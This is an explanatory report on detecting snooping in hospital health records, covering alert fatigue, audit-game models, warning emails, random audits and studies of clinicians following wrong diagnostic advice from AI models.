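Even a hospital with enough reviewers has to keep them attentive when there are dozens of false alarms for every real violation. People tend to respond less to alerts as they become more numerous or repetitive, which is called *alert fatigue*. The evidence for this comes from clinical systems, such as ones that warn doctors about drug interactions or remind them that a patient is due a vaccine.

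Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, compared two explanations for alert fatigue. The first is *cognitive overload*, in which people receive more alerts than they have the time or mental capacity to sort. The second is *desensitization*, in which people stop responding to a particular alert because they have seen it so often. A hospital could reduce overload by removing useless alerts, whereas desensitization might call for changing how an old alert looks.

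The study covered 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013. They received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts, and a typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders. The team could not judge whether each alert was useful, so they measured repetition instead. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already received the alert for the same patient in the same year.

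Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of acceptance, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders was associated with a 10% drop. Clinicians with an above-average share of repeated reminders accepted 17% of their reminders, compared with 25% for the others. The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference to acceptance, so being busier does not alone explain the lower rates.

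Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians became desensitized to six newly introduced reminders, as acceptance showed no pattern of decline over time. However, the test was small, with 46 clinicians, and the paper cites an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Not all of the results point to overload, since clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders. The study was also observational, so it cannot establish that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. Patients with several illnesses trigger more reminders, and a doctor seeing a sick patient may have good reason to leave some for another day. The team adjusted for the number of illnesses, but that is a crude measure of how demanding a visit is.

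Acceptance also does not show whether a doctor paid attention to an alert. A doctor may read a warning carefully and rightly override it, or accept one without reading it. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites about what they think when alerts appear. Some failed to notice alerts at all. Others recognised an alert by its title or colour and dismissed it without reading further, and one compared the routine to "whack-a-mole". But some alerts that doctors dismissed quickly had still prompted a useful thought, and many doctors did not feel fatigued when they handled alerts this way.

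Several of these doctors did describe becoming desensitized. An error or a change of role could make them read properly again, but the habit tended to return. Interviews rely on people's insight into their own behaviour, and a sample of 20 volunteers is too small to show how common the habit is. Still, Newton and colleagues give a good reason not to treat a falling acceptance rate as a direct measure of fatigue, or a steady rate as proof that people are paying attention.

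Other recent evidence also links alerts to reduced vigilance and extra work, but doesn't establish the size of the effect. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, cites a study of UK hospital nurses in which those who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. The results relied partly on the nurses' ratings of themselves, and wards with many alerts may differ in other ways. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, also from 2026, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts from patient-worn sensors. False alarms added to nurses' work, and some staff switched alarms off. Another 14 studies found positive effects, so alerts can help when they give staff information they can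 act on.

This may apply less to privacy officers. A drug warning interrupts a doctor during other work, but reviewing access alerts is a privacy officer's main task, so she has less reason to dismiss them in irritation. However, an alert may show only that two people share a surname.

The effect of repeated alerts is the finding most likely to apply to privacy officers. Vanderbilt's method removes repeats only within a single day, so a nurse who cares for her neighbour during a ten-day hospital stay could trigger a new alert on every shift. By the fourth alert, the officer knows the explanation and may close the fifth from memory. She may do the same with an alert three weeks after the neighbour has gone home, when the nurse no longer has a reason to look at the record. Grouping the alerts from the hospital stay into one case would save the officer time and make the later alert easier to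 notice. No study described here has tested this on privacy officers.

### When is time really saved?

To judge a vendor's or researcher's claim that a monitor reduces review work, a hospital needs to know who measured the time, what they compared it with, and whether they looked for violations that the new system missed. The Vanderbilt papers don't show how much time a monitor saves, because they compare strategies by a calculated score rather than timing reviewers before and after a change. The National Data Guardian's interviews concern the shortage of time and do not compare products.

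The comparison matters because few hospitals can review every alert, and software can save only the time that staff already spend on review. In the invented example, removing 80% of the 1,938 alerts would save about 130 hours a day if staff had been reviewing them all. If they had time for only 50, it would save at most the four hours or so they spent on those. They will probably still spend four hours a day on review, but they may find more violations. A hospital that used to investigate only complaints will have more work after adding even an excellent monitor.

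Review workload and positive predictive value can both improve even when the software causes the hospital to miss more violations. Suppose the software also removes nine of the 18 real alerts. About 388 alerts remain, nine of them real, so the positive predictive value rises from 0.9% to 2.3%. The vendor could truthfully advertise 80% less reviewing and more than double the positive predictive value, but the hospital would miss 11 of its 20 daily violations instead of two.

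This is a particular danger with software that learns from which alerts people ignore. The 2026 review of prescribing alerts lists such software among the proposed remedies for alert fatigue, along with ranking alerts by severity and asking clinicians to justify overriding the most serious. Each has proved feasible at single sites. A system that learned from privacy officers' habits might drop neighbour alerts because officers close them quickly. If they close them quickly because they have no time to ring the ward, the software would be dropping alerts because of a staff shortage, whether or not the alerts were worth investigating.

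The share of alerts that count as useful can depend on which alerts are included. *Development and implementation of “Check of Medication Appropriateness” (CMA)* describes a system that flags questionable prescriptions. It produced 92,050 alerts in 18 months, and 27% of them led to an electronic note. But that total includes warnings that the system sent automatically. Of the other 39,481 alerts, 7% led to a note and another 1.6% to a note and a phone call. A buyer who heard only the 27% figure would expect far less wasted checking than the staff experienced. Both 27% and 7% are well above the 0.9% in the invented access example, although a note about a prescription is not the same as a confirmed violation.

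Removing repeat accesses is among the safer ways to save time, because reviewers can still check every pair of employee and patient. At Vanderbilt it cut the number of accesses by about four fifths. But it can discard useful evidence, because an employee who opens her ex-husband's record nine times in one day looks more suspicious than one who opens it once by mistake. A system can keep this evidence by showing one alert with the number of accesses.

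Reviewers need to test other filters directly by investigating a random sample of the alerts that the software removed. In the example, the software removed about 1,550 alerts a day, nine of which were real violations. Checking 500 of the removed alerts would take around 42 hours and find about three violations. That would use more than ten days of review time for a team with four hours a day, but the team could spread the checks over several weeks.

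## How can limited review time be spent to best effect?

A hospital that can check only some of its alerts wants to catch people who have already snooped and deter others. It also needs to know what its monitor misses. Most of the evidence on how to divide review time concerns health records, but only one study, a trial of warning emails, observed how employees reacted. Most of the rest comes from mathematical models that combine real alert counts from Vanderbilt with assumptions about what snoopers want.

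### The audit game

An *audit game* is a mathematical model of an auditor and a person deciding whether to break the rules. The hospital first commits to checking a certain share of each type of alert. The person knows those shares and weighs the gain from reading a record against the risk of getting caught, then chooses the type of access that offers the best balance, or stays away. Los Angeles police have used a related model to randomise checkpoints on the city's airport roads.

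In the 2019 version by Yan and colleagues, the hospital must keep within its review budget:

sum over all alert types of (share checked × number of alerts × time per check) ≤ review budget

They count every check as one unit of time, so a budget of 50 means 50 alerts a day. If the hospital checks a share *p* of one type of alert, a snooper who sets off such an alert can expect to gain

(1 − p) × gain − p × penalty

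He stays away if this is negative, which happens when

p > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

For an employee who looks up someone with the same surname, the paper puts the gain at 400 points and the penalty at 2,000. The hospital must therefore check more than 400 ÷ 2,400, or one in six, of these alerts. With 197 of them a day, that takes about 33 checks. The same sum for all seven types gives:

| Employee and patient share | Alerts a day | Gain | Penalty | Share to check | Checks a day |
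|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 197 | 400 | 2,000 | 16.7% | 32.8 |
| Department | 29 | 400 | 2,250 | 15.1% | 4.4 |
| Neighbourhood | 140 | 450 | 2,500 | 15.3% | 21.4 |
| Address | 11 | 600 | 2,500 | 19.4% | 2.1 |
| Surname and neighbourhood | 25 | 650 | 3,000 | 17.8% | 4.5 |
| Surname and address | 15 | 700 | 5,000 | 12.3% | 1.9 |
| Surname, address and neighbourhood | 43 | 800 | 6,000 | 11.8% | 5.1 |
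| **Total** | **about 461** | | | | **about 72** |

The total exceeds all three budgets the team tested (30, 50 and 70). Plain surname matches are so common that they take up almost half of the checks.

In the model, a hospital with too few checks to deter snooping does best by making every type of access equally unattractive to a snooper. With 50 checks a day, it would check about 11% of same-surname alerts, and a snooper could expect a net gain of about 139 points from any type of access. With 70 checks, his expected gain would fall to about 13 points, but the modelled snooper is perfectly rational, so he would still open the record unless the hospital made 73 checks a day.

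Real employees will not all stop committing violations once the hospital makes 73 checks a day. The payoffs are an expert's estimates, and the result depends heavily on them. If employees felt the penalty for a same-surname look-up as 1,000 points instead of 2,000, that type alone would need 56 checks a day. The calculation also assumes that an officer who checks a violation always recognises it. If she recognised only half, the hospital would need about 144 checks a day. Because the calculation uses average counts, 33 checks would cover less than one in six surname matches on a busy day.

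Staff also need to know how likely a check is. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a theoretical paper on auditing in general, notes that if the auditor does not openly commit to an audit rate, people respond to the rate they think applies. A hospital that checks one in six alerts but never tells anyone may deter very few people. It could publish the rate, or at least tell staff each quarter how many accesses it investigated.

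In principle, a hospital can also make up for few checks with heavier penalties. Doubling the penalty for a same-surname look-up to 4,000 points would cut the necessary checks from 33 to 18. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Detecting and Deterring Unauthorized Access to Personal Health Information*, guidance from around 2015, shows how uneven real penalties were. One nurse who read the record of her boyfriend's estranged wife lost her registration for six weeks. A pharmacist who posted prescription details of women from her church on Facebook received a four-month suspension and a $4,000 fine. A doctor in Alberta looked up her partner's former spouse and others 21 times over 15 months, using the accounts of 12 colleagues who had not logged out. Her regulator suspended her for 60 days. Any alert at the time would have pointed to a colleague, so neither more checks nor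 a heavier penalty would have deterred her much.

In the 2019 tests, recalculating the shares throughout the day as alerts arrived brought almost no improvement over fixed shares. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reaches a similar result for false claims, such as those of benefit applicants who understate their savings. Under its assumptions, an agency that adjusts its audit rates after seeing the claims does no better than one that fixes them in advance. The proof doesn't transfer directly to hospitals, because the applicants choose what to report, whereas a snooper chooses whose record to open. Still, both results favour simple rates that a hospital can announce and keep to.

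### Warning users before the record opens

A break-the-glass prompt shows the same warning to everyone who opens a certain kind of record. The system in the 2019 paper instead decides for each suspicious request whether to show a warning. If it warns only some users, the hospital can concentrate its checks on them and make the threat of a check credible.

The hospital with 50 checks a day can use about 21 of them on its 197 same-surname alerts. Without warnings, a snooper faces a risk of about one in nine, which is too low to deter him. The system could instead warn roughly 129 of the 197 users, and officers could check 21 of those, or one in six. A snooper who saw the warning would give up. The other 68 users would get neither a warning nor a check. About two-thirds of same-surname snoopers would therefore give up, and the rest would read the record without being caught.

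A snooper could try to beat this system by cancelling after a warning and trying again until none appears. Yan and colleagues answer that cancelling reveals who the person is, and they reserve 1% or 5% of the budget for repeated attempts. A snooper could also wait until late in the day, when the officers' budget might have run out. To guard against this, the system assumes near the end of the day that more alerts are still to come than past days would suggest.

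In the team's calculations, warnings improved the hospital's score by 16% with a budget of 30, 47% with 50 and 77% with 70. The score combines the estimated harm from snooping with the harm from scaring away other users, so a 77% improvement doesn't mean that snooping fell by 77%. Nobody tested the optimised warnings on employees.

The estimated burden on other users does come from observed data. In three months of logs from Vanderbilt's existing warnings, 18.6% of warned users gave up the access. Yan and colleagues count this as a loss because, they reason, snoopers are so rare that nearly all of these users must have been doing their jobs. At that rate, about 24 of the 129 users in the example would give up each day. Some may have clicked on the wrong patient and lost nothing. But a nurse who is covering an unfamiliar ward and shares her patient's surname might go without the allergy list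 or interrupt a colleague to get it.

Whether warnings are worthwhile depends on how much harm the hospital attributes to each abandoned access. The tests used 1, 5 or 10 points, compared with 400 for failing to catch a same-surname snooper, although no perfect measure exists, according to the paper. By its formula, warnings on same-surname alerts are not worthwhile at the start of a day if each abandoned access counts for more than about 11 points. A hospital should therefore not send them if it would rather miss one snooper than scare off 37 users with proper reasons. An emergency department might well have that preference, while an administrative office that opens records for billing might not.

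### Warning employees afterwards

A warning email sent after an access cannot delay treatment. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* reports a trial in which four of the 219 employees (2%) who were emailed a warning on the night of their unauthorized access made another by the end of July 2018, compared with 90 of the 225 (40%) who received no warning.

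Those 90 employees committed 326 further violations, 313 of which involved the same patient as the employee's first violation. The email therefore mostly stopped people from returning to a record they had already opened, as a worried relative might do to follow someone's illness. The trial provides much weaker evidence about whether the email would stop an employee from opening a different patient's record, because the unwarned group committed only 13 such violations.

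The gap between 2% and 40% is far too wide to be due to chance, but there are reasons to expect a smaller effect elsewhere. The trial took place at one academic medical center, and its data are from 2018. One of the three authors, Nick Culbertson, was chief executive and co-founder of Protenus, which sells access monitoring, as Protenus' *JAMA Open Network Article* states. Protenus sponsored the trial.

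The published account also has errors and inconsistencies. It labels the trial "nonrandomized" but describes a random selection of employees, and the registry entry, copied in MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, calls the trial randomized. If someone picked the recipients by judgement, the two groups may have differed from the start. The registry entry gives the main outcome as violations within 12 weeks, whereas the paper counts them until the end of July. The methods section also contains a sentence about comparing hospitals' Medicaid costs, which evidently belongs to a different study.

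A more important caveat is that the center disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the 40% figure comes from employees who had been caught and then left alone. Most hospitals would have spoken to them after the first violation. The trial therefore doesn't show that an email works better than a prompt call from the privacy office.

The email also did more than remind employees. The sample that MedPath reproduces names the patient and the date, says that the privacy office is investigating a potential breach, and asks the employee to answer questions within five days. These details may help explain why the email worked when other messages to hospital staff have not. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports an eight-month randomized experiment with 19,500 health system employees, in which two kinds of training did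 little to stop them falling for fake emails. Being tricked is different from choosing to snoop, but general training also doesn't tell employees that someone has noticed what they did the day before.

Someone at the hospital has to read the replies to such an email. That is manageable at two a day, but a hospital that emailed everyone behind Vanderbilt's 461 daily alerts would have hundreds of replies to read, most of them from innocent people. The trial doesn't show how innocent employees react to an accusation, because the center later verified that every unauthorized access in it was a real breach. A hospital could avoid most of these problems by sending the email only when the match is strong or when an officer has found no work-related reason for the access.

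### Ranking alerts or closing them automatically

Commercial monitors usually score each alert by risk, and reviewers start with the highest scores. Imprivata (2026), which sells one such product to hospitals, advertises that it explains 99% of accesses and leaves staff with the 1% that are "truly suspicious". Customers can cap the number of alerts a day and let the software close low-risk ones. These are marketing claims, published without error rates. At a hospital with 192,000 accesses a day, 1% would still be 1,920 alerts.

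If the scores are informative, ranking finds more violations per hour than random choice, but its predictability is a weakness. Yan and colleagues (2018) compared several strategies on Vanderbilt's logs and found that working through alert types in a fixed order of severity tended to do very badly, because snoopers could choose a type that the auditors would never reach. Auditing the types in a random order, or with random limits on each type, generally did better. Their own method, which sets limits for each type and varies the order at random, did best and deterred every simulated snooper at 90 or more checks a day. The figure of 90 depends on payoffs that they call ad hoc, and it isn't comparable with the 72 above.

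With the 2019 alert counts and 50 checks a day in order of severity, officers would check all 43 alerts that match on surname, address and neighbourhood, then seven of the 15 that match on surname and address. They would never check alerts that match only on surname or only on neighbourhood, so an employee who worked this out could look up her neighbours without being checked.

How much this matters depends on whether snoopers plan ahead. A father who opens his daughter's test results has probably not studied the audit policy, so ranking works well against people like him. An employee gathering material for a custody dispute may be more careful. A hospital could use most of its 50 checks on the highest scores and draw the rest at random from the remaining alerts. It would give up a few likely catches each week, but every type of alert would have some chance of being checked.

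Closing alerts automatically saves the most time, but it adds to the risk created by ranking, because a person normally never sees a closed alert. It is easiest to defend when the software has found a specific reason for the access, as in explanation-based auditing, and hardest when the alert only had a low score. Imprivata keeps automatically closed alerts and their logs available for later review, and contrasts this with rival products that do not, but the feature is useful only if someone reviews those alerts.

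### Finding what the software missed

Investigating alerts shows how many of them were real, but not how many violations produced no alert. Suppose two hospitals each investigate 100 alerts and confirm 20 violations. If the monitor missed 5 other violations at the first hospital and 80 at the second, it caught 80% of all violations at the first but only 20% at the second. Reviewers at both hospitals would see the same results, and investigating the alerts more carefully would not reveal the difference.

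To estimate the number of misses, a hospital has to draw cases at random from those the software closed or never flagged, and investigate them as thoroughly as it would an alert.

Several Canadian health organisations already make random checks. Ontario Health's *Electronic Health Record Privacy Auditing and Monitoring Policy* (2026) requires manual random audits at least once a year, alongside continuous automated monitoring. It also directs hospitals and other custodians that view the shared records to randomly audit their own staff's use. Health PEI's *Privacy Matters* (2025), a staff newsletter from Prince Edward Island, mentions monthly random audits. Around 2014, Canadian Healthcare Technology reported that Trillium Health Partners, a three-hospital group near Toronto, manually audited the records of ten randomly chosen patients each week.

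Such checks may be too small to find many violations. If each of the ten records had 100 accesses, Trillium's staff would have looked at 1,000 accesses a week. At the rate in the earlier invented example, one violation in 9,600 accesses, they would find about five a year. Choosing patients instead of single accesses still makes review quicker, because a reviewer can check everyone who opened a record against the ward's rota at the same time.

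Finding no violations in a small sample is weak evidence that violations are rare. As a rule of thumb, a reviewer who checks *n* random cases and finds no violations can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. If she checks 300 automatically closed alerts and finds none, up to 1% of all such alerts could still be violations. For software that closes 1,550 alerts a day, that would mean as many as 15 missed violations daily. Among 190,000 unflagged accesses, there could still be about 570 violations even after 1,000 checks that found none.

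The hospital can make better use of the same review hours by sampling different groups at different rates. It might check one in 20 accesses to the records of patients in the news, one in 50 automatically closed alerts, and one in 10,000 of everything else. Each violation found in the first group then represents about 20, and each in the second about 50. The estimate of total violations stays unbiased as long as staff pick at random within each group and record the rates. If they pick whatever looks odd, they may catch more people, but they can no longer estimate how many they missed.

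Random checks of unflagged accesses do little to deter snoopers directly. If a hospital checks 1,000 of 190,000 accesses, each has about a 0.5% chance of being checked. By the audit game's formula, that would deter only someone who feared the penalty about 190 times as much as he wanted the information. The audit game would miss the clerk who reads about her ex-husband's new partner, because the game is built on the assumption that every violation sets off an alert, and hers does not. Random checks can show the hospital that cases like hers exist, so that it can write a rule to flag them.

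## How often do clinicians accept wrong advice from a model, and what reduces it?

Clinicians often accept wrong advice from a model, but published rates range from about 7% to nearly 80%, depending on the task and on how researchers count. Some of the higher figures include mistakes that clinicians would have made without the model. The experiments all concerned diagnosis or treatment rather than access decisions, and most used written cases or images instead of live patients.

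### Experiments with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues describe a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

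Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Wrong advice also reduced the share of cases in which participating physicians put the right diagnosis first, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors made no difference to the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. Scores were lower even though using the chatbot was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

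The trial had no group working without AI, so the 14 points may combine the effect of being misled by wrong advice with the effect of missing the help that the other group got from correct advice. An older American experiment measured these effects separately. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or some combination of these.

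Without AI, the clinicians got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, and a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3. Accuracy with the two models therefore differed by about 14 points here too, but a fifth of that difference came from the standard model's improvement over no AI. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that the biased model's harm came mainly from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients did not have.

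The largest drops come from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
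|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The researchers had given the radiologists a reason to trust the suggestions and then made almost a third of the suggestions wrong. A hospital's model should make fewer errors, but its users might also have less practice at spotting them, so the experiment does not show how many errors they would miss in ordinary use.

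### Which mistakes did the model cause?

A clinician can agree with a wrong suggestion without being influenced by it, because the features that misled the model may mislead a person too. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologists' final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of those 120.

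The pathologist agreed with the model in 93 of the 120 cases where it was wrong (77.5%), but in 81 of those 93 the pathologist's diagnosis without AI was also wrong. In the other 12, or 10% of the model's errors, the pathologist was right without the model and wrong with it. The 10% figure understates the effect of wrong advice because it counts cases where the pathologist had no correct diagnosis to abandon. At most 39 of the 120 unaided diagnoses can have been correct, so wrong advice overturned at least about 31% of the correct ones (12 of 39).

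A hospital should use the 31% to estimate how often the model misleads people who would otherwise be right, and the 77.5% to estimate how many errors get past the pathologist. In some of the 81 cases, the model may also have done harm by confirming a mistake that the pathologist would have caught on a second look. Overall, though, it did far more good than harm, since 477 diagnoses were wrong without AI and right with it.

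In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had thirteen Spanish family doctors interview 260 simulated patients by voice. The model generated suggestions in every consultation but the doctors saw them in only some, to account for mistakes that a doctor and the model would make independently. When the doctors could see a wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When it was hidden, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%).

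The visible suggestions therefore seem to account for about 17 percentage points of the 57%. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points fewer matches to 37 points more. Overall, the assistant improved the doctors' work, and after adjustment they included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult. One of the three researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

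Another approach is to record the clinician's answer before showing the advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then again two weeks later with a model's estimate in view. Wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement at a rate of about 7%. An earlier review found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

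A yes-or-no measure works poorly for estimates, because a person can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers therefore calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move toward it, divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If a pathologist first says 40%, sees the model's 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. People give other people's advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, while family doctors in one study of cancer risk gave a model's advice a weight of about 0.54. A weight of 0.5 can be sensible if the adviser is independent and about as good as the person asking.

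In a related analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the model's estimate influenced the expert's final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Time pressure increased the model's influence. Experts under time pressure did not abandon correct judgements more often, but they made larger errors when they did. A department that counted such errors without measuring their size would therefore miss some of the harm from rushing.

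Evidence from real clinics is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which a chatbot prepared referral reports for specialists. Clinical notes did not differ systematically between doctors with and without these reports, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But comparing notes overall cannot show what doctors do with the occasional report that is wrong.

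### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu argue that the drop in accuracy in these experiments, usually attributed to a bias specific to machine advice, may be the ordinary effect of wrong information. A mistaken laboratory report would also lead to worse diagnoses, and few people would blame those on a bias towards laboratories.

Following an adviser who is sometimes wrong can be reasonable. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 75% of cases and a model is right in 90%. If she always follows the model, she accepts all its errors, but her error rate falls from 25% to 10%. An experiment that reports only her performance on cases where the model was wrong would make her look careless. Always following the model is a problem only if she could have recognised some of its errors with a reasonable amount of checking.

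To test the objection, researchers would have to give the same wrong advice to two groups, telling one that it came from a model and the other that it came from a colleague. If both groups did equally badly, the machine label would not be the cause. A third group with no advice would show how many mistakes people make anyway. Qazi and colleagues included neither a colleague group nor a group without advice.

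In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) compared advice labelled as coming from AI with advice labelled as coming from a human. Each of the 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine received eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but some participants were told that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

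Wrong advice made both groups of physicians much less accurate, whichever label it had. The label had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, although a small effect remains possible, particularly among the internal and emergency physicians. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. It does not show how a real chatbot compares with a real colleague, because the advice was identical under both labels. A chatbot's fluent, confident prose might be more persuasive than a colleague's brief remark. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

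The experiment also lacked a group without advice, so it can't show how many of the mistakes the advice caused. The 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues included a baseline without advice, and one of its nine cases came with a consultation from a hypothetical colleague. That case could resolve the objection only if the colleague made the same mistakes as the biased model.

Gaube and colleagues describe 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians as susceptible because they gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, which was only twice per person. If every radiologist had an even chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, 25% would fail both times by luck, and another 25% would succeed both times. The actual figure for radiologists was 28% in each case. A hospital would need many more cases per person to identify staff who are unusually easy to mislead.

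### Distrust does not stop people from following advice

The radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labeled as AI, but they followed it about as often. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study with mostly nurses, similarly found that participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

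In the first experiment of *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, also from 2026, physicians treated patients with an effective drug while an AI system wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to it. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them. Physicians' general attitude to AI made no detectable difference, and neither did how reliable they thought the system was.

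A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for watching what people do, though it has some value. A review of 45 studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), found that clinicians' initial attitudes usually predicted how often they accepted a model's advice. In two of the studies, clinicians with negative views of AI accepted advice more often when they believed a person had given it.

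### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians also make mistakes by ignoring correct advice from a model. Küper and colleagues studied 223 dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025). When the dermatologists' first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was correct, they took the advice in only 139 of 1,384 decisions (10%). When their first answer was correct and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 decisions (86%).

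These dermatologists rarely accepted wrong advice because they rejected nearly all advice. They gained 139 correct answers from the AI and lost 82, so their accuracy hardly changed. A hospital that measured only how often they accepted wrong advice would count them as a success, even though they rejected the correct answer 1,245 times.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* similarly reports that doctors looking for disease in Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made the wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Correct suggestions led them to change a wrong diagnosis to the right one in only 8% of cases.

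Any remedy that simply makes clinicians more sceptical will also lead them to reject more good advice. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for *appropriate trust*, accepting advice only when it deserves acceptance. To find out whether a remedy achieves this, researchers have to count the good advice people reject as well as the bad advice they accept.

### Explaining the model's reasoning

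One popular remedy is to show clinicians an explanation of the model's output, so that they can notice when its reasoning is poor. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave half of their participants images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. When the model was biased, the images highlighted areas unrelated to the patient's condition, which should have made the bias easy to notice.

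Clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 percentage points with the explanations, compared with 11.3 without them, a difference well within what chance could produce. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A heat map that highlights the wrong part of the chest is useful only to someone who knows that the model should be using a different part.

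Explanations have had little effect in other tasks too. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. In the 2023 prescribing experiment *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors did not follow the AI significantly more when its recommendations came with explanations. Some participants thought the factors listed in the explanations made no physiological sense.

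The studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed disagree about explanations, and about which clinicians benefit most from AI:

| Question | Findings |
|---|---|
| Do explanations improve clinicians' performance with AI? | Better in 5 studies, no effect in 6, worse in 2 |
| Do explanations increase trust and similar attitudes? | Increase in 4, decrease in 3, no effect in 3 |
| Who improves more with AI? | Non-experts in 6, experts in 2, both about equally in 9 |
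| Do experts follow AI advice less than non-experts? | Less in 5, no clear relationship in 5 |

Part of the disagreement about explanations comes from combining results for correct and incorrect advice. Two studies found that explanations made clinicians more willing to accept correct advice, which improved their results. Three found that explanations were more likely to hurt clinicians' performance when the AI was wrong, because they made its mistakes more convincing. But two others found that explaining wrong advice reduced trust in the model.

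The results on expertise are mixed for a similar reason. Experts tend to accept less advice of any kind, so a poor model misleads them less often, but they also benefit less from a good one. Junior doctors have more to gain from the same model because they make more mistakes without it.

### Showing confidence or hiding doubtful advice

Another remedy is to tell clinicians how reliable the advice is. A 2026 trial with 72 physicians used two *nudges*, cues meant to prompt a second look without restricting their choices. One showed the model's baseline accuracy, and the other used a colour code to show its confidence.

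A physician who knows a model's baseline accuracy can judge how much to trust it in general, but not which answers to doubt. Colour-coding answers by the model's confidence could help with that, if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 cases wrong and marks 20 answers amber for low confidence, including six of the wrong ones. A physician who rechecks only those 20 can catch at most six errors. The other four are marked green, which could make the physician more likely to accept them than if they had no label.

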